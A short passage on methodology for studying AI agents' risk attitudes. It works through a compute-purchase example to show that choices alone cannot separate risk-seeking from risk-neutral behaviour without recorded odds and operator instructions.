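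An agent's records could help show whether fitted utilities hold across tasks and guide behaviour, but only if they included the options it turned down and the odds it believed it faced. Suppose an agent buying computing time can pay $100 for a guaranteed slot, or $60 for one that the provider may cancel, in which case redoing the work costs $250. The agent takes the cheaper slot. If the chance of cancellation is 20%, the expected cost is $110, so the agent appears to be seeking risk. But a risk-neutral agent that put the chance below 16% would make the same choice. The purchase alone can't show which explanation is right, but an estimate of the odds that the agent recorded before buying would help.

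The agent's instructions also matter. If its operator had told it to keep the upfront price below $80, the purchase would be evidence of that rule, not of the agent's attitude to risk. A useful study would therefore record and vary the instructions, and compare the agent's choices with predictions made beforehand from its questionnaire answers.
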